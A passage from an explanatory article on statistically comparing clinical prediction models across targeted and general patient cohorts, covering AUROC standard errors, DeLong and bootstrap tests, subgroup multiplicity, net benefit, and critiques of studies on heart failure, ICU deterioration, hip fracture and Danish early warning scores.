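- With repeated scores, both cohorts need the same unit of analysis (patients or single scores), the same intervals between scores and the same rule for silencing alerts. If the analysis uses peak scores, patients with and without the outcome should have similar numbers of chances to reach a high one.

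The starting point is the hardest of these to equalise, because most people in the general population never have a referral. Researchers can check how much it matters by starting follow-up later, for instance after six months, and including only people who have not yet had the outcome. In the earlier example with early and late cases, this would remove all the early ones, and the AUROC would be 0.70 in both cohorts instead of 0.86 in referred patients and 0.74 in the general population. The model's advantage in referred patients would then be limited to the first six months. That could still be useful to a doctor who sees patients on the day of referral, but it would not mean that the model predicts later illness better in referred patients than in the general population.

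## Is the difference between two cohorts larger than chance?

Two cohorts with the same outcome, horizon and starting point can still give different AUROCs by chance, because each is only a sample of the patients it could have included. Every ovarian cancer model had a higher AUROC in the oncology centres, but the researchers tested all the models on the same women, so these results are not independent confirmations. If the oncology centres happened to see tumours that were unusually easy to classify during the study, every model's AUROC there would have been higher.

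### The standard error of an AUROC

The standard error (SE) measures how much an AUROC would typically vary between samples of the same size from the same population. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for it, where A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of cases and n₀ the number of non-cases:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both outscore the same non-case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random case outscores two non-cases. The formula needs them because pairs that share a patient are not independent. A single case with a very low score spoils every pair it belongs to. Researchers can count Q₁ and Q₂ in their data or approximate them:

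Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 in a cohort with 30 cases and 300 non-cases. Q₁ is then 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

SE = √[(0.16 + 29 × 0.0267 + 299 × 0.0711) / 9,000] = 0.050

The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.050, or about 0.70 to 0.90. It is wide because the 9,000 pairs come from only 30 cases. Ten times as many non-cases would reduce the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.049, while four times as many cases would reduce it to 0.026.

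The formula is an approximation. Newcombe's variant, which *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* applies to planning validation studies, replaces n₁ and n₀ in the top line with their average and gives 0.042 for the same cohort. Symmetric intervals also become inaccurate when the AUROC is close to 1. For an AUROC of 0.905, Hanley and McNeil compare a symmetric interval of 0.845 to 0.965 with a more exact one of 0.824 to 0.951.

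### Which test fits which comparison?

To test a difference between two AUROCs, we divide it by its own standard error:

z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05. The correlation r describes how closely the two AUROCs would rise and fall together if researchers repeated the study with new patients. It depends on which patients the two cohorts share.

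| Comparison | Shared patients | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in one cohort | All | Paired test, such as DeLong's |
| One model in two separate cohorts | None | Independent test, with r = 0 |
| One model in a subgroup and in the whole population | The subgroup | Independent test against the remaining patients, or resampling of patients |

When two models score the same patients, a sample that is easy to classify raises both AUROCs, so the correlation between them, r, is usually positive. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how much statistical power researchers gain by accounting for this correlation. Suppose two AUROCs differ by 0.07 and each has a standard error of 0.05. Then z is 2.2 if r = 0.8 and 1.0 if r = 0.

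DeLong's test estimates r from the data. For each case, it finds the share of non-cases that each model ranks lower, and for each non-case, the share of cases that each model ranks higher. It then measures how these shares vary between patients and how closely the two models' shares agree. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes software for this test and shows how much the correlation can matter. In its example, one ROC curve was smoothed in two ways and each version was compared with the original. One method changed the area by 1.5 percentage points and the other by 5.1, but the smaller change had a much smaller p-value because that smoothed curve was more closely correlated with the original.

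DeLong's test assumes that the models are finished and the test patients are new. In cross-validation, the training sets overlap, so the results from different parts of the data depend on each other. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models that were equally good by design. On one dataset, DeLong's test gave false positives in 21% of comparisons after one round of cross-validation, instead of the intended 5%, and in 77% after 30 rounds.

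A targeted cohort and a separate general cohort share no patients, so r is 0 and there is no correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. Detecting a difference therefore takes many patients. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each cohort needs 176 cases and 176 non-cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, even with a one-sided test. A smaller study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

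The third comparison causes the most confusion. A subgroup's patients also count towards the population's result, so the two results are correlated. Stata (2014) hosts an explanation for proportions, which include sensitivity. If the subgroup supplies a share W of the cases, then

population − subgroup = (1 − W) × (rest − subgroup)

The subgroup differs from the whole population only if it differs from the rest of the population, so researchers can compare those two separate groups with a test for independent samples. Treating the subgroup and the whole population as independent would make the standard error of the difference 73% too large if the subgroup were half of the population, and 11% too large if it were a tenth.

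This equation does not hold for AUROC, because the population's AUROC also includes pairs with one patient in the subgroup and one outside it. In the earlier example with age groups, the model ranked old people better than it ranked the rest, but worse than it ranked the whole population.

Researchers can use a bootstrap to compare the subgroup with the whole population. They draw patients from the population at random with replacement, calculate both AUROCs in the resample, subtract one from the other, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used this method with 10,000 resamples to compare two subpopulations.

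Researchers also define "the rest" differently. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, leaving out older women and younger men. That may sharpen the contrast, but the natural comparison for a targeted cohort is with everyone outside it.

### When one patient supplies several records

All these tests treat each row of data as a separate patient, but in hospital data this is often wrong. For example, *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* calculates the AUROC of its final model over sets of vital signs, and one patient can have many sets. Six sets from a stable patient contain little more information than one, but the tests count them as six patients.

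Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, simulated studies of 100 subjects with six test results each. When a subject's results were nearly identical and disease status never changed, 95% intervals from resampling single results contained the true AUROC only 55% to 57% of the time. Resampling subjects with all six of their results raised this to 94% and made the intervals about 2.4 times as wide, as we would expect if the 600 results held only as much information as 100 independent ones (√6 ≈ 2.4). Both methods worked when results from the same subject were almost unrelated.

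*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients this way, keeping all of each patient's images together. The problem can be worse in a targeted cohort, because sicker patients have more tests and admissions. If some patients appear in both cohorts, researchers should resample them once for both, so the interval accounts for the overlap.

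### The best of ten subgroups

The standard error describes an AUROC that researchers chose to look at before seeing the results. Suppose they instead divide a population into ten subgroups, each with 30 cases and 300 non-cases, and the model's true AUROC is 0.80 in all of them. The highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best subgroup should therefore score about

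0.80 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.88

The worst should score about 0.72. A report that picked out these two would describe a large difference where there was none.

If researchers retest the model on new patients from the highest-scoring subgroup, the expected AUROC is 0.80. The subgroup scored highest because its chance error was large and positive, whereas the error in the new sample is zero on average. This expected drop is called regression to the mean. The ten original scores and the retest are eleven draws from the same distribution, so the retest has a one-in-eleven chance of being the highest.

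Testing each of the ten subgroups at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Holm's version uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, then relaxes it to 0.05/9 for the next smallest and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Robin and colleagues' software does not make these corrections automatically.

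A stricter threshold reduces false findings but does not correct the estimated size of the difference. Suppose the model's true AUROC in one subgroup is 0.85, and we compare it with a known value of 0.80. With a standard error of 0.05, the measured AUROC would have to be about 0.94 to pass the threshold of 0.005. Any result that passed would therefore show a gain of at least 0.14, when the true gain is 0.05.

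Researchers can prevent this problem by naming one subgroup before they see the results (pre-specification). Selection then does not bias that subgroup's AUROC upward, although the confidence interval is as wide as before. The bias returns if they name ten subgroups in advance and highlight the best one. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results.

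Shrinkage corrects the estimate using the same data, by moving each subgroup's AUROC towards the average:

shrunken AUROC = average + B × (observed − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs across subgroups. If τ were 0.03, B would be 0.26 and a score of 0.88 would shrink to 0.82. Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting SE² from the variance of the observed AUROCs. In the example with ten equal subgroups, this would give a value near zero, and every score would shrink to about 0.80. However, shrinkage also pulls a truly exceptional subgroup towards the average. *Model-based metrics* (2021) develops a more elaborate method of this kind, which uses a second statistical model to estimate performance in small groups.

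A new sample gives an estimate that is independent of the original search if researchers fix the model and the subgroup definition first. The sample also needs enough cases to give a narrow interval. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* recommends checking subgroup differences in independent data and repeating the analysis without the smallest subgroups to see whether the pattern persists.

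Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) followed part of this advice in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used a clustering algorithm to find 15 subgroups in a set of about 22,000 chest X-rays. In a second set of similar size, the AUROC of a model that detects an enlarged heart ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the subgroups. After a Bonferroni correction, they report a significant AUROC difference only for the subgroup at 0.67.

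The team's own intervals suggest that other subgroups also differed from the whole set by more than chance. One had an AUROC of 0.79 ± 0.02, against 0.86 ± 0.01 for the whole set, a gap that an independent test should easily detect. The intervals may be too narrow, however, because the team resampled images and some patients may have had several. The algorithm grouped images partly by the model's own predictions, and the subgroup that scored 0.67 had consistently high predictions. This probably explains its low score, since a narrow range of predictions lowers the AUROC, as in the examples of case mix.

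### Age and ethnicity in a heart failure study

Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on records from Glasgow to predict a first hospital stay for heart failure three years ahead (*Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records*). They tested it on 8,977 patients, 945 of whom had the outcome, and compared its AUROC across 16 subgroups defined by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation.

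| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40–71 | 2,182 | 0.852 |
| Age 71–79 | 2,170 | 0.859 |
| Age 79–86 | 2,248 | 0.889 |
| Age over 86 | 2,377 | 0.840 |
| White | 8,151 | 0.859 |
| Asian | 140 | 0.940 |
| Black | 113 | 0.932 |
| Mixed or multiple ethnicity | 120 | 0.945 |

The published confidence intervals for the AUROC are far too narrow. The interval for the whole test set is 0.860 to 0.861, while Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 0.845 to 0.875. Drozdov and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples, and an interval for the average AUROC across those samples would be about as narrow as theirs. That interval shrinks as the computer draws more samples, so its width is a poor measure of how much the AUROC would vary in new patients.

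For the 79–86 age group, DeLong's test gave p-values of 0.03 to 0.05. None would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even the four age groups, which requires 0.0125. The researchers matched controls to cases by age, so each group probably had roughly 236 cases, which gives standard errors of 0.014 to 0.016. With those errors, a single test of whether the four AUROCs differ by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.12. Shrinkage would reduce the 79–86 group's AUROC from 0.889 to about 0.87. There is also no gradual trend with age, and it is hard to see why the model would do best at 79 to 86 and worst in the next age group.

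AUROCs were higher in the ethnic groups, but the evidence for a real difference is much weaker. In the full dataset, 8% of patients of mixed ethnicity had the outcome, which implies about 10 cases among the 120 in the test set. The standard error of the AUROC is then about 0.05, so the gap between 0.945 and 0.859 is only 1.7 standard errors. The model's PPV of 100% in this group is probably based on only two flagged patients, because its sensitivity was 21%.

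The published p-values of 0.001 to 0.03 make the ethnic differences look more certain than this calculation does. DeLong's method can perform badly in small groups, and Sutariya and Petersen use a different method for groups of 50 or fewer. Drozdov and colleagues note that an earlier study also found better discrimination in Black patients, but they think their own result is probably an artefact of small numbers. Their abstract reports "significantly better" performance without that warning.

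*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) treats a similar result more cautiously. It uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for patients about whom different models disagree. Estimated disagreement was high in a small subgroup defined by age and heart disease, but the author did not class the subgroup as high priority because the estimate was too uncertain.

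### Sicker patients in intensive care

Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference in Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients*. Their model predicts dangerous circulatory failure in intensive care patients with heart disease. They built it in one American database, tested it on 50,949 admissions in another, and then divided those admissions by SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing.

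| SOFA score | Admissions | Share with the outcome | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 38,143 | 11.9% | 0.834 (0.829–0.839) |
| 6 or more | 12,806 | 26.2% | 0.866 (0.862–0.871) |

Gao and colleagues report a z of 9.03 and describe the test as one for correlated AUROCs. But no admission can be in both groups, so the comparison calls for an independent test. We can calculate that test from the published intervals, which imply standard errors of about 0.0026 and 0.0023:

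z = (0.866 − 0.834) / √(0.0026² + 0.0023²) ≈ 9.3

This is so close to 9.03 that the description may be wrong even though the calculation was right. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives larger standard errors of 0.0038 and 0.0042, but z would still be 5.7.

The admissions came from 41,512 patients, so some patients appear more than once and may even be in both groups. Resampling patients would account for this. But the published standard error would have to be more than four times as large to make the difference non-significant, and an average of 1.2 admissions per patient is very unlikely to increase it that much. The number of comparisons also doesn't matter much here, since Gao and colleagues made only five.

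With so many patients, small differences can also reach significance. The AUROC was 0.848 in men and 0.841 in women (p = 0.045), and 0.849 in patients under 65 and 0.840 in older patients (p = 0.016). Neither result would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, though the difference by age would narrowly remain significant under Holm's method. Gao and colleagues sensibly call both differences minimal.

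They conclude that the model is "particularly effective" in the most severely ill patients. The test supports only the claim that the AUROC is higher in the group with high SOFA scores. It doesn't explain the difference, which may arise because the two groups differ in case mix or because the predictors are more informative in sicker patients.

The definition of the outcome may be another reason. To count as a case, a patient needed signs of unstable circulation, signs of poor blood supply to the tissues, and a confirmed cardiac cause. SOFA scores rise with low blood pressure, drugs that support it, and poor kidney function, so many high scorers may already have met the first two conditions. The model would then mainly have to identify which of them had a cardiac cause, and its predictors include previous heart attacks, heart failure and coronary disease. That task could be easier than predicting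 deterioration in patients whose circulation is still stable.

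## When does restricting a model to a targeted group help patients?

Gao and colleagues' model had a higher AUROC in sicker patients, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But that doesn't mean a hospital should use the model only for those patients. The AUROC doesn't measure what doctors do when the model flags a patient, how much harm a false alarm causes, or how many people outside the group fall ill.

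### The case for targeting

The most obvious reason to restrict a model is to reduce false alarms. The model in the earlier table of predictive values sets off about 12 false alarms for each true case at a prevalence of 1%, but only about one at a prevalence of 10%. Staff who have just answered a dozen false alarms may well take the next alarm less seriously.

A hospital that flags fewer patients can also do more for each one, such as sending a team to the bedside instead of leaving a note in the record. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that called such a team automatically. Hospitals that used it had fewer inpatient deaths, although this association can't prove that the calls saved lives. Each call takes staff away from other patients, which is a good reason to reserve calls for groups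 in which many of them will be justified.

Finally, a model can help only if its result could change what happens next. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* argues that a warning score must add to what is already clinically evident, and that staff must be able to act on it. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee either. In one trial in emergency patients, a machine-learning score had an AUROC of 0.84, but doctors changed the treatment plan of only 1 of 644 patients, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Targeting helps if it picks out patients whose doctors are undecided, but it can make the model less useful if everyone in the targeted group would get the same treatment anyway.

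### Net benefit

To compare these gains with the harm of false alarms, we need to put both on one scale. Net benefit does this by counting true positives and subtracting false positives, each weighted by the harm of a false alarm:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients assessed, and t is the cut-off as a probability. The weight follows from the choice of cut-off. A doctor who acts at a risk of t or more must be indifferent at exactly t, where the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm:

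t × benefit of a true positive = (1 − t) × harm of a false positive

At a cut-off of t, the harm of a false positive is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive. At a cut-off of 10%, this ratio is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

A model's net benefit means little until we compare it with the net benefit of flagging everyone or flagging no one, which doctors could do without the model. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model potentially useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of both alternatives. Researchers often check this with decision curve analysis, which plots the net benefit of all three strategies over a range of reasonable cut-offs.

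ADNEX shows why a model's net benefit should be compared with that of treating everyone. In the 894 women with ovarian tumours, its net benefit at the 10% cut-off was 0.44. Most of that came from the high prevalence. Nearly half of the women had cancer, so giving all of them advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The unrounded difference is 0.014, or 14 more net true positives per 1,000 women. This is equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women, with no additional missed cancers, so the model is still worth using.

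### One model, three cohorts

The same calculation for the perfect model in the general population, the referred cohort and the enriched cohort gives these results at a cut-off of 10%:

| | General population | Referred cohort | Enriched cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| True positives | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| False positives | 165 | 165 | 75 |
| Net true positives | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
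| Net benefit of the model | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | −0.054 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.017 | 0 | 0.044 |

Net benefit is five times as high in the referred cohort as in the general population only because we divide by 200 patients instead of 1,000. The model flags the same 200 people in both, so the total is 35 − 165/9 = 16.7 net true positives either way.

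In the hospital, the model flags every patient at this cut-off, so using it is no better than flagging everyone without it. In the enriched cohort, the model does not flag the 100 low-risk patients, which makes it better than flagging everyone by 0.044. But the researchers chose to recruit those 100 patients, so the gain would apply only to a clinic that sees a similar mix.

We can also calculate how much each flag contributes. If a patient's real risk is p, flagging that patient adds, on average,

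p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

At the 10% cut-off, flagging a high-risk patient adds 0.3/0.9, or one third, of a true positive, so the 50 high-risk patients account for all of the 16.7. Flagging a medium-risk patient adds nothing because the benefit equals the harm.

A well-calibrated model flags only patients whose risk is at or above the cut-off, so by this formula none of its flags has a negative expected value. Excluding some of those patients can't raise the total net benefit, even if it raises the average.

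Restricting a model to the targeted group can raise the total number of net true positives if its predictions are wrong outside that group. Suppose another 300 people who were never referred had a predicted risk of 12% and a real risk of 4%. Flagging them would lose 300 × 0.06/0.9 = 20 net true positives, more than the model gains from everyone else. The hospital should then either restrict the model or recalibrate it for those people.

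Targeting can also save work. Net benefit does not include the cost of running a model, which may require a blood test or a nurse's time. If each assessment cost one hundredth of the value of a true positive, assessing all 1,000 people would reduce the net benefit from 16.7 to 6.7. Assessing only the referred patients would leave 14.7, minus the cost of choosing them. At the 10% cut-off, though, the hospital could also avoid the cost of assessing the referred patients by treating them all without using the model.

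Something similar happened with real patients in *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19* (2021), which tested models in people already in hospital with the disease. NEWS2 adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. One model combined NEWS2 with age, and another added further predictors. For intensive care or death within 14 days, treating everyone was the best strategy at one site for cut-offs up to 30%. At three sites, neither model beat the default strategies for the same outcomes within three days.

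### A different decision needs a different cut-off

A family doctor decides whether to refer a patient, but the specialist who sees the referred patients may be deciding whether to do an invasive test. If the specialist would do the test only at a risk of 20% or more, the harm of a false alarm is a quarter of the benefit of a true positive. The model then flags only the 50 high-risk patients and has a net benefit of (20 − 30/4)/200 = 0.063, compared with −0.031 for flagging everyone. The model is therefore useful in the hospital at a threshold of 20%, although it was useless there at 10%.

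Net benefit needs to be calculated separately for each group, at that group's own cut-off. The specialist therefore shouldn't read this result off a decision curve for the general population, where the model's net benefit at a 20% cut-off is 0.013. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) warns that a whole population's net benefit can mislead when subgroups value the consequences of a decision differently. It also cites earlier advice against taking a subgroup's net benefit from the combined curve, because prevalence and the distribution of predicted risks may also differ.

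Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by prevalence, so its maximum is 1 in every cohort. This helps when comparing cohorts with different prevalences, but it doesn't remove the effect of case mix. At the 10% cut-off, the perfect model has a standardised net benefit of 0.33 in the general population, 0.48 in the referred cohort and 0.62 in the enriched one. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists also object to standardising, because the number of people who could benefit is part of a model's value.

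### The cases outside the group

The referred cohort contains 35 of the general population's 51 cases. A study in the hospital can't count the other 16, so its sensitivity needs a correction before anyone applies it to the population:

population sensitivity = share of cases in the group × sensitivity within the group

At the 40% cut-off, the model's sensitivity is 57% in the hospital, but it flags only 39% of the population's cases (35/51 × 20/35). At the 10% cut-off, it flags all of the hospital's cases but only 69% of the population's.

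Missing those 16 cases may still be the right choice. They are scattered among 800 low-risk people, so flagging that whole group would cause 49 false alarms for each case found. A doctor with a cut-off of 10% would accept at most nine. But a cheap and safe intervention, such as a repeat blood pressure check, might be worth doing at a risk of 1%. At that cut-off, flagging all 1,000 people yields 41.4 net true positives, compared with 33.3 from flagging only the referred patients.

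A targeted programme can miss most cases. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) followed 3.5 million people in Sweden aged 50 or over who had not recently had osteoporosis medication. Swedish guidance favours screening people who have just broken a bone, but that rule identified only 12% of the people who broke a hip within two years. Their model, FRACTURE-ML, used national records to estimate everyone's risk and identified 84%.

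Axelsson and colleagues call the accompanying loss of specificity "limited", but specificity fell from 98% to 79%, which means about ten times as many false alarms. If 1% of people break a hip within two years, roughly what the study's totals suggest, the model finds 720 more cases per 100,000 people and causes about 18,800 more false alarms, or 26 for each extra case. That may be worthwhile if flagged patients are sent for a bone scan, but less clearly so if they are given years of medication. The team has not yet tested the model outside Sweden or in practice.

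### Would a simpler score do as well?

Even when a model is useful in a targeted group, its usefulness may come from only a few of its inputs. To test this, researchers need to calculate the complex model's score and a simple score for the same patients, at the same moment and with the same outcome. They can't compare the complex model in one cohort with the simple score in another, because even the same perfect model had different AUROCs in the three cohorts.

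Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores, three commercial AI tools and three simple sums of points, in 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. According to Inside Precision Medicine, only one of the AI tools, eCART, predicted deterioration better than NEWS. The most widely available AI tool, the Epic Deterioration Index, did worse than NEWS. A hospital could not have learned this from the Epic tool's AUROC alone.

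A complex model should also face a simple model built from recent data, because an old bedside score may be easy to beat. Shah and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of predicting deterioration in the same patients, with each cut-off set to catch half of the cases:

| | PPV | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 3.4% | 28 |
| Logistic regression | 3.1% | 31 |
| NEWS | 2.0% | 49 |

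Replacing NEWS with the neural network would avoid 21 false alarms per true case, but replacing it with logistic regression would avoid 18. The Swedish hip fracture study also found little gain from a more complex model. FRACTURE-ML, a neural network with 2,500 predictors, had an AUROC of 0.88 at two years. A version with 35 predictors had an AUROC of 0.87, and ordinary regression models with 35 and 400 predictors did about as well.

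*Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a score that adds age and sex to NEWS. In a population where 24 of every 1,000 emergency patients die in hospital, the new score with a 5% cut-off would identify an additional 15% of the deaths, or about 3.6 per 1,000 patients, with no more false alarms than NEWS. The improvement did not appear in the youngest patients in the validation cohort, whose mortality was very low.

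The best simple score may also be different in the targeted group. Covino (2026) compared five scores in 50,645 Italian emergency patients aged 80 or over. NEWS had the highest AUROC overall, but another simple score, REMS, performed most consistently in patients aged 94 or over. A complex model for very old patients should therefore outperform both REMS and NEWS.

### Early warning scores in 15 Danish hospitals

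The 2025 Danish preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* makes the clearest recent claim that a complex model helps mainly in a targeted group. It compared four scores for predicting death within 24 hours, using more than two million admissions from 2018 to 2023.

| Score | Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGB-EWS | Vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and medical history | 0.932 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
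| NEWS | Vital signs | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |

XGB-EWS is a machine-learning model made of many decision trees. It ranked patients best, but its largest advantage over NEWS in net benefit, at any cut-off in the range tested, was 1.8 deaths correctly identified per 10,000 patients. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with slightly fewer admissions and an overall figure of 1.9. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, summarises the published results by NEWS score:

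| Change in correct identifications per 10,000 | XGB-EWS instead of NEWS | NEWS-Light instead of NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (NEWS 0 to 4) | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| High risk (NEWS 7 or more) | +78.1 | −60.2 |

These are net true positives, so they already account for any change in false alarms. The overall gain of 1.9 per 10,000 is about five extra deaths identified per hospital per year. According to the preprint, identifying a patient at risk of dying only sometimes saves the patient's life.

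All these figures depend on a correction for treatment. When a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, even if the patient would have died without treatment. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) treats this as a kind of censoring, because the intervention hides what would have happened without it.

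The Danish team used propensity weighting to reduce the problem. A propensity is a patient's probability of getting a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. The usual form resembles the weighting for patients lost to follow-up, except that each untreated patient also represents similar treated patients.

Suppose doctors treat 60 of 100 patients with similar records, and 3 of the 60 die. Of the 40 untreated patients, 10 die. The raw death rate is 13%. The probability of no treatment is 0.4, so each untreated patient counts 2.5 times (1/0.4), and the estimated death rate without treatment is 25%.

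The estimate is right only if the treated and untreated patients were alike. For instance, doctors may withhold intensive treatment from someone who is already dying. If the data do not include that decision, the weighting makes the treated patients seem more likely to die without treatment than they were. The high-risk group is the most vulnerable to this error, because doctors probably treat most patients with a NEWS of 7 or more. If doctors treated 95% of these patients, each untreated patient would count 20 times.

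### How much of the contrast comes from the death rate?

The gain from XGB-EWS was 87 times as large in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. Some of that difference is unavoidable because net benefit can't exceed prevalence. If 10 in every 10,000 low-risk patients died within a day, even a perfect model could identify only 10, so a gain of 78.1 would be impossible.

Yesil gives no death rates or confidence intervals for the two groups. Suppose 0.1% of the low-risk patients died. XGB-EWS would then have identified an extra 9% of the deaths in that group. If 8% of the high-risk patients died, the gain in their group would be 10% of the deaths, and the difference in death rates would explain nearly all of the contrast between the groups. If only 4% died, the gain would be 20%, and the model would have added about twice as much per death in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group.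 The obvious next step would therefore be to divide each group's gain by its death rate, as standardised net benefit does.

The death rate is unlikely to explain the results for NEWS-Light, because the loss from removing blood pressure and temperature was about 600 times as large in the high-risk group. A more likely reason is that NEWS defines the groups. Many patients reach a score of 7 because of points for blood pressure or temperature, so a score without those points would rate them as less ill. Few patients with a NEWS of 4 or less have many points from either.

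Defining the groups this way also puts NEWS at a disadvantage against XGB-EWS. Everyone in the high-risk group has a high NEWS, so a low enough NEWS cut-off flags the whole group. XGB-EWS can still separate these patients using their laboratory results and history. The comparison is therefore useful to a hospital that already sorts its patients by NEWS, because it shows how much XGB-EWS adds after that sorting. It doesn't show that machine learning predicts death better in sick patients than in others. Groups defined by age or diagnosis would be a fairer test of that.

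Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, examine the added information more directly by pairing each patient who died or went to a hospice with survivors who had the same score on SOFA-2, an updated version of the organ failure score. SOFA-2 can't rank the patients within a pair, so its AUROC among them is 0.5 by definition, and anything higher must come from other data. Their neural networks identified the higher-risk patients better than existing tools did.

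Yesil recommends simple scores for low-risk patients and complex models only for high-risk ones. The number of extra identifications lost under that policy depends on the size of each group. Suppose 90% of Danish admissions had a NEWS of 4 or less and 1% had a NEWS of 7 or more, and that the published gains all applied at one cut-off. Each group would then contribute about 0.8 of the 1.9 extra identifications per 10,000 admissions. A hospital that used XGB-EWS only for the high-risk group would keep about 40% of the total gain while running the model on 1% of its patients.

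## What tests show whether the gain will hold in deployment?

The Danish gains were measured in past admissions. A hospital that wants to use XGB-EWS only for its sickest patients, or to rely on any other model because it scored well in a targeted group, needs to know whether the gain will hold next year with its own patients and staff. No single study can settle that, but a series of checks can get fairly close, because each one rules out a different false explanation for the model's higher accuracy.

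### Writing the plan down first

The easiest check is to write a dated plan before anyone sees the results. The plan has to define the intended patients precisely enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether the patient belongs, such as "inpatients aged 60 or over whose first NEWS after admission is 7 or more" rather than "high-risk inpatients". It also specifies the comparison group, the moment of prediction, the outcome, the horizon and the cut-off. A team that keeps to the plan can't pick the best of ten subgroups afterwards or switch to whichever horizon gives the highest AUROC.

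The team must also freeze the model, including both its weights and the code that fills in missing values or chooses between two blood pressure readings, because that code also affects the score. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for delirium (sudden confusion, common in older inpatients) that went through three successive versions at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Results for one version are only indirect evidence about how the next will perform.

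The plan also needs a definition of success. Van Calster and colleagues complain that researchers often declare a model "validated" because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the confidence interval from the new data includes the original AUROC. Neither rule has a scientific basis. To support a claim that the model ranks targeted patients better, its AUROC in those patients should exceed the model-based c-statistic, which already accounts for case mix. If the model is claimed to be useful in that group, its net benefit at the planned cut-off should be higher than that of both flagging everyone and flagging no one.

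### Enough patients, taken as they come

The test should include every eligible patient in the order they arrive, and report how many dropped out and why. This keeps borderline patients in the sample and avoids comparing obvious cases with healthy controls, which inflates the model's apparent accuracy.

The test also needs enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Many studies fall short. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* found that published tests of cardiovascular models had a median of 861 patients and only 68 events.

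Even 100 cases per cohort is too few for comparing two cohorts. If each had 100 cases and 900 non-cases, and the AUROC was about 0.80 in both, the observed gap would have to exceed about 0.075 to be statistically significant. Estimating the gap to within 0.03 would take about 630 cases in each cohort.

Who runs the test may also matter. In the same review, AUROCs were 9.8% higher when the model's developers reported the test in the paper that introduced the model than when unconnected researchers ran it. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other features of the studies, so it justifies caution but doesn't prove bias.

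### Several hospitals, and the spread between them

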